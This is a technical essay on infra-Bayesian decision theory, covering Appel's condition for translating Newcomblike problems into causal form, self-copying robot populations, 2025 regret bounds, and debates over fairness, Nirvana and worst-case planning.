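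Repeating the noisy game is not enough to satisfy Appel's discounted condition, because a misprediction may occur only in the first round. The agent exposes this misprediction with probability 0.01, yet it almost certainly changes what the agent sees in that round, so *x* can still be no more than about 0.01. Appel's condition has to cover agents whose rewards in every later round depend on whether the first box was full, whereas Gelb's losses are separate for each round, so a single bad round hardly matters to a patient agent. Repetition therefore helps only an agent whose interests in the different rounds are separate.

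Kosoy thinks we shouldn't expect learners to succeed when pseudocausality fails. She argues that a learner must drop a hypothesis when it observes something the hypothesis rules out, whereas full updatelessness may require the agent to keep following the policy that was best under that hypothesis. She suspects an impossibility theorem exists here but has not stated one. Any such theorem would have to exclude the learner that tries out whole policies, since that learner succeeds against a perfect predictor.

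### A population of robots that copy themselves

A problem can depend on the whole policy even if nobody predicts anything. Kosoy's example is a population of learning robots in an environment that can copy them, memories included. We pick a robot at random at some late time and examine its memories. If copying tends to follow a certain observation, that observation will be more common in the robots' memories than it was in the physical events.

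In one of Kosoy's examples, a robot can be in one of two states, which we can picture as a red room and a blue room. Action *c* sends it to either room with equal probability. Action *a* turns a robot in the red room into two robots and does nothing in the blue room. Action *b* does the same with the rooms swapped. Suppose all the robots alternate between *c* and *a*. After each *c*, half of them have just entered the red room. The next *a* doubles their number, so two thirds of the population remember entering the red room. If the robots alternate between *c* and *b* instead, only one third remember it.

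The frequency of an observation in the robots' memories thus depends on what they do after making it. No ordinary environment behaves like this, because its response to *c* can't depend on whether *a* or *b* comes next. The frequencies also depend on when we ask, so a robot can't use a single ordinary distribution for all times.

Kosoy deals with this using the correspondence between acausal and causal belief functions. An imaginary opponent chooses a time *n* and guesses the robots' policy up to that time. She simulates the whole population under the guessed policy and picks one robot's memory at random. The real robot then receives the observations in that memory one by one. It enters Nirvana as soon as it acts differently from the memory, or after time *n* if it never does. Nirvana gives a reward of 1 here, not infinity.

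We can apply Appel's ratio to one visit to the rooms followed by one chance to copy. The worst error occurs when robots copy themselves in both rooms but the opponent guesses that they do so only in the blue room. The opponent then draws a memory of the red room with probability 1/3, in which case the robot exposes the error by copying itself. With the correct guess, the probability of the red room would be 1/2. The distance between the two distributions is 1/2, so the ratio is 2/3, and no other error gives a lower one. Ignoring delay, the translation is therefore faithful for this single round if ordinary rewards are at most two thirds of Nirvana's.

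Kosoy concludes that if the resulting hypothesis is learnable, the average robot will learn it. At times much later than 1/(1 − γ), with γ close to 1, the population's average utility will then be at least close to the best value under the hypothesis. She expects this value to equal the highest average the population could achieve, but has not checked this. The argument also works if some robots count for more than others, as long as the weighting is fixed, so the robots don't first have to agree on how to count copies.

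### Regret bounds and experiments from 2025 and 2026

Learnability requires only that regret vanish eventually. A regret bound also limits how much a learner can lose over a given number of rounds. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that chooses an action in each of T rounds and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A model M assigns a closed, convex set of distributions over observations to each action. In every round an opponent may pick any member of the set, taking everything that has happened into account. If V(M) is the best worst-case reward per round under M, the regret is

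REG = max [ T · V(M) − expected total reward ],

where the maximum covers every environment that stays within M. If the world is kinder than M requires, the agent may earn more than V(M) per round and have negative regret.

The general bound depends on how much reward the agent must risk losing if the true model is one that it could barely distinguish from its current estimate by experience. If this quantity shrinks fast enough as the estimate improves, and the agent can estimate well enough, then regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so the average regret per round tends to 0.

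Appel and Kosoy analyze two cases in which regret grows roughly as √T, so with a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on the average loss per round falls to about a tenth. In *robust linear bandits*, linear equations determine which distributions each action allows. *Tabular robust Markov decision processes* are models like the tiger model, with finitely many states that the agent can observe. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, the regret is at most about H√(S³AT), apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). The new algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret of order √T.

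Their general framework can include predictors, although they don't discuss any. An action may be a whole policy for one episode, and an observation may be everything that happens in that episode. A model then assigns each policy a set of distributions over courses of events, so it is a belief function for one round. The general theorem doesn't require this belief function to be causal, so even transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor fits. The result is again the whole-policy learner, but with a better method of using what it learns about one policy to judge others.

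The bound for Markov decision processes doesn't extend to most problems with predictors. In counterfactual mugging, for example, Omega's prediction must be the same whether the coin lands heads or tails, and the agent can't see it. If the model contained only observable states, the opponent could act on heads as though the agent would refuse to pay, and withhold the prize, but act on tails as though the agent would pay. The opponent would then never risk a contradiction. Kosoy says that counterfactual mugging needs the fuzzy kind of model with hidden states. When she wrote, nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for such models, though she thought it very likely that one exists.

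*On multiagent online problems with predictions* (2025) analyses competing agents who use predictions to decide when to rent and when to buy. Its results implicitly assume causal decision theory, and it lists the interaction between prediction and choice in Newcomb's problem as an open question.

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It stores its uncertainty as a finite list of pairs (*m*, *b*), the extreme points of an inframeasure, and updates each pair separately. It had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in an environment where some probabilities were unknown, and it chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. These results are experimental and don't include a regret bound. The program handles only problems without changing states, in which the agent acts without first observing anything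 about the current round. Newcomb's problem is the only one of the five standard problems that fits this description, so the experiments don't test the cases in which exposure is uncertain.

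## Other accounts of a fair problem, and objections

Philosophers argued about the fairness of Newcomb's problem long before Appel used the term. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) and David Lewis (1981) held that such problems unfairly punish rational behaviour. Lewis called his paper "Why Ain'cha Rich?", after the taunt that people who take only B can aim at people who take both. On this view, the wealth of people who take only B is no evidence that they chose well, because the predictor has set aside the million for people who give up $1,000 for no good reason.

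### What makes a problem a fair test

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor doesn't care about anyone's reasons. She would fill the box even for a causal decision theorist who was going to take B alone on a whim. Informally, they call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs about it are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem, including what it would do in situations that may not arise. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in his earlier work on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. Someone could design problems that favour an agent who always picks the alphabetically first option, but success in them wouldn't make this a sensible way to choose.

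A mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone who follows evidential decision theory is unfair, because she rewards a method and not an act. A mind reader is also unfair if she offers people some other problem but pays those who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that neither mind reader would pay someone who follows functional decision theory. They claim that no rival theory outperforms it in any fair problem they have been able to construct.

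By this standard, transparent Newcomb is fair, because the predictor considers only what the agent would do if it saw both boxes full. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz lists it among the cases meant to show that we need functional decision theory. But with a perfect predictor, the problem fails Appel's condition for every positive *x*, because an agent that the predictor wrongly expects to take both boxes never sees them full.

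A problem can also be an unfair test and still have a faithful causal form. When the mind reader pays evidential decision theorists, two agents with the same policy may receive different amounts. A belief function takes only the policy as input, so it has to allow for both payment and non-payment under every policy. The payment is then an unknown feature of the environment, and the translation into causal form loses nothing.

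| Problem | Fair as a test of decision theories | Faithful causal form |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | yes | yes |
| Transparent Newcomb, perfect predictor | yes | no |
| A million for following evidential decision theory | no | yes |
| A million for being disposed to take both boxes in a Newcomb's problem that never comes | no | no |

If Newcomb's problem does come the next day, both answers in the last row change to yes. The agent's history then includes both days, so the payment depends on what the agent does in the problem, and a wrongly judged agent is certain to expose the error. Yudkowsky and Soares's verdict therefore depends on where one problem ends and another begins. In Appel's setting, a history covers everything the agent ever does, and the answer depends on whether the agent ever reaches the relevant situation.

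Appel's condition can't settle whether a contest between two agents is fair, because it concerns a single belief function. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who keeps a copy of Fiona, a functional decision theorist, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Carl, a causal decision theorist, can work out what the copy will do and act differently, but Fiona can't, because the copy does whatever she does. Carl and Fiona therefore have different belief functions for the same set-up. Each function has a faithful causal form, yet the contest is rigged against Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know of a principled way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another, so they leave their notion of fairness informal.

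Kosoy would bring the two standards together by counting a problem as fair only if it is pseudocausal, because agents can't be expected to learn problems that aren't. She accepts the drawback that an agent in those other problems may wish it decided differently. She also allows for a criterion weaker than pseudocausality but stronger than the one that advocates of updateless choice have in mind. But the learner that tries out whole policies succeeds in repeated transparent Newcomb, so learnability justifies requiring pseudocausality only if we exclude such learners.

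Which problems count as fair changes again under infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later theory by Kosoy in which hypotheses describe the world from outside instead of from the agent's point of view. Kosoy at first cited the theory in support of her standard, then corrected herself. A physicalist agent would leave A behind in a straightforward repeated version of transparent Newcomb, even with a perfect predictor.

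It may still fail in more complicated cases. In one of her examples, the agent presses one of two buttons and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills box B only if the agent would take B alone after either button. An updateless agent takes B alone. A physicalist agent may take both boxes, because it regards whoever pressed the other button as someone else with unpredictable behaviour. Appel's translation also gives the wrong answer here. If Omega wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes after the button it doesn't press, the agent finds B empty and can't expose the error. The value of taking B alone then falls from 0.999 to 0, below the 0.001 for taking both.

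In her other example, Omega considers only what the agent would do after a green light, but the light is always red. An updateless agent resolves to take only B on green, so it can take both full boxes on red. A physicalist agent may take both boxes on either color, since an agent that remembered a green light would conclude that its assumptions about the world were wrong.

### The arbitrary scale of utility

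The zero and unit of a utility scale are ordinarily conventions, as they are for temperature. It therefore looks suspicious that a problem whose largest *x* is 0.01 fails the condition when the agent's utilities run from 0 to 1, but passes when we divide all the utilities by 100.

The suspicion is partly mistaken, because dividing the ordinary utilities while leaving Nirvana at 1 is not a change of units. Let *m* and *M* be the lowest and highest ordinary utilities and *N* the utility of Nirvana, all on any scale we like. Appel's theorem then requires

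(*M* − *m*) / (*N* − *m*) ≤ *x*.

Multiplying all three utilities by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the ratio. In Parfit's hitchhiker, dying costs $1,000,000 and the best outcome costs nothing. With a driver who is 99% accurate, the largest *x* is 1/99, so Nirvana has to be worth at least $98 million, whether utilities are counted in dollars or cents.

But the agent's preferences don't determine that sum, since it could never obtain Nirvana. Appel treats the value of Nirvana as an adjustable parameter, with a tradeoff between translating more problems and limiting the agent's incentive to contradict its own hypotheses.

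Appel gives no rule for setting the dial, and this part of the objection remains unanswered. Without a setting, we can rank problems by their largest *x* but can't sort them into fair and unfair. The only distinction that doesn't depend on the setting is between problems that allow some positive *x* and problems that allow none. In transparent Newcomb, this distinction separates a perfect predictor from one who errs once in a billion, and it is odd for fairness to depend on so small a difference.

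### Whether Nirvana explains anything

A mathematician who spent three months studying infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy's mentorship wrote a mostly critical review of it. The reviewer found surprisingly few theorems that hold for infra-Bayesian agents but not for earlier models of an ideal agent, though hardly more than two people had worked on the theory. The reviewer also doubted that real agents would come close enough to the ideal for such theorems to help predict their behavior, and advised newcomers to try the underlying problems in their own way first. The reviewer did consider the theory a success on Newcomblike problems, and thought its failure in transparent Newcomb was minor because a little randomness could fix it.

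A reader of the review disputed this. The reader argued that giving wrong predictions an enormous utility ensures that the worst case is never one of them, which has the same effect as excluding them by hand. On this view, the theory contributes nothing to the solution, and the agent takes only B because we told it to ignore every case in which doing so would be a mistake. The reader saw transparent Newcomb as evidence of this problem, not as an edge case.

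Appel replies that nobody needs to add Nirvana by hand. If we start with uncertainty about whole histories and update on the agent's policy in the most obvious way, contradictions automatically receive the highest utility, and Nirvana is only a name for the state they lead to. Kosoy adds that the fuzzy models don't need the imaginary state.

Crossing out cases by hand is also difficult when a misprediction is only partly contradictory. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging, Omega wrongly predicts that a payer will refuse. She contradicts the prediction on tails but not on heads. If we cross out tails and rescale the probabilities, she is certain to get nothing, which is worth 0.0099. A refuser's worst case is also 0.0099, so she has no reason to pay. If we cross out the whole misprediction, paying keeps its value of 0.5, but we must discard every case with even the slightest chance of a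 contradiction. That is equivalent to an infinitely good Nirvana and has the same drawback. If we instead give contradictions a value of 1, they count in proportion to their probability.

The device also changes decisions that causal decision theory gets wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares object that when a causal decision theorist considers what would have happened had she acted otherwise, she describes a world in which a perfect predictor made a mistake. In Death in Damascus, they offer her a truly random coin for $1. She knows that Death will find her wherever she chooses to go, and that the coin would give her an even chance of escape. But she holds Death's location fixed when she compares her options, so at least one of staying and fleeing looks as good as the coin or better, and she declines it. The causal version of the problem also contains mistaken predictions, but it marks them as contradictions.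 In the worst case, the agent is certain to die without the coin and has an even chance of escape with it, so she buys it.

These replies show that Nirvana is more than a way of hiding unwanted cases. But they don't answer the reader's main point, because the translation doesn't explain why a prediction should vary with the policy. The belief function contains that dependence from the start. Functional decision theory has the same gap. It needs a graph of how changing a decision procedure's output would affect everything else, and Yudkowsky and Soares call deducing such a graph from observation perhaps the largest open problem in the theory.

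The reader was also right that transparent Newcomb is more than an edge case. The small amount of randomness the reviewer suggested is enough only if Nirvana is infinitely good or the game lasts very many rounds.

### The resemblance to evidential decision theory

In Newcomb's problem, the infra-Bayesian method appears to reproduce evidential decision theory with no credence in wrong predictions. Its defenders concede this, but point out that the two differ in counterfactual mugging, where an evidential reasoner who has seen tails keeps her $100 while an infra-Bayesian agent pays.

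This reply works against an evidential reasoner who updates on what she sees, but not against one who chooses a whole policy before seeing anything, by comparing the expected utilities conditional on each policy. The latter reaches the updateless verdict in all five standard problems and pays Omega. A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* made a similar point, asking why we shouldn't simply combine ordinary Bayesian beliefs with updateless choice. The answer there was that Bayesian learners may do badly when realizability fails, meaning that the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses. Sets of distributions were introduced to deal with that.

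So the answers infra-Bayesianism gives on the standard problems are no reason to prefer it. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* accepts that functional decision theory gives the best answer in all its examples, including the one in which the infra-Bayesian agent fails. It presents infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation whose advantage is that a learning program can run it.

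Evidential decision theory requires a reasoner to have a prior probability for her own act, which a belief function does not. This difference remains even in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Wolfgang Spohn's 1977 observation that extreme priors can make an evidential reasoner do anything.

### Planning for the worst

Choosing by the worst case can make an agent easy to exploit. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer whose program will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. She runs the program only if she predicts payment. A victim who chooses by the worst case would pay, because refusing could lose $1,000,000. But if the probability that she wrongly predicts a refuser will pay is 0.0009, refusing loses $900 on average and paying loses $1,000, so the victim should refuse.

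Now suppose the victim knows only that the error rate lies between 0 and 0.0015. In the worst case, the expected loss from refusing is $1,500, so a cautious victim adopts a policy of paying and faces blackmail every time. A victim who used the midpoint would expect to lose $750 by refusing, and would refuse.

Kosoy replies that infra-Bayesian agents apply the worst case only within each hypothesis and average over hypotheses as usual. For example, an agent needn't plan for a stroke in the next few seconds if it has learned a hypothesis that puts a low upper bound on the chance of one. It assumes the worst only about what it neither knows nor could learn. A victim who had dealt with many blackmailers could learn a tighter bound on the error rate, though this is little help to a victim who meets only one.

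This reply doesn't fix losses caused by the translation itself. For example, the hitchhiker who was unsure whether the driver could predict her still chose to cheat after averaging over two hypotheses in this way.

Someone who dislikes pessimism also cannot keep the causal version and just replace the decision rule. In counterfactual mugging, paying is worth 0.5 in the environment that fits a payer and 0.505 in the one that fits a refuser. Refusing is worth 1 in the first environment and 0.0099 in the second. The table applies three rules to these numbers. A policy's regret is how much less it is worth than the better policy in the same environment.

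| Rule | Paying | Refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst case | 0.5 | 0.0099 | pay |
| Highest average, with equal weights | 0.502 | 0.505 | refuse |
| Smallest maximum regret | 0.5 | 0.495 | pay nothing |

The last two rules fail because they count the payoff of 1 that a refuser gets by contradicting the prediction as a real benefit. Another rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. With these numbers, it recommends paying only if the worst case's weight is above about 0.503.

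In the discussion of *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, a reader asked how its rule relates to one by Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung, which minimises the largest weighted regret. The reply was that they differ and that regret-based rules combine poorly with learning. When an opponent controls the environment, an agent may need an impractical amount of experience to keep its regret low, even in a Markov decision process. This is a reason to prefer worst-case utility to worst-case regret, but it doesn't show that an agent should be so cautious, and Appel's theorem doesn't help someone who rejects the worst-case rule.

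### Predictors too accurate to catch

The remaining objection is that the condition excludes the cases that make predictors interesting. Perfect transparent predictors are the extreme example, but the condition also excludes Parfit's hitchhiker, even when the driver is only 99% accurate.

Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint about causal decision theory also applies here. An agent may be certain that the predictor in transparent Newcomb never errs, yet the causal version values its best policy by what would happen if she erred.

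Appel replies that these problems are still good decision problems in acausal form. An agent that compares whole policies under the original belief function will pay the perfect driver and take only B when both boxes are full, but it lacks a model that works one step at a time.

Kosoy goes further and doesn't expect learners to succeed in such problems. The reader who objected to Nirvana replied that a good learner ought to solve them anyway. Kosoy's position also leaves the agent dissatisfied with how it decides. An agent that plans with the causal version values paying the perfect driver at 0. It would give up almost 0.4 in utility for a device that visibly forced it to pay, although in the original problem it could do just as well by resolving to pay, without giving up any utility.

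A participant in an earlier online debate about fairness proposed a way around such disputes. If one decision theory does well on some problems and another does well on the rest, an agent can work out which kind of problem it faces and apply the theory that suits it. Here, the agent would use the causal version when *x* is large enough and compare whole policies otherwise. It would need to know the belief function already and have few enough policies to compare. Parfit's hitchhiker and transparent Newcomb, as philosophers state them, meet both requirements. The objection has no answer yet for an agent that makes many decisions, at least one of which involves an accurate predictor.
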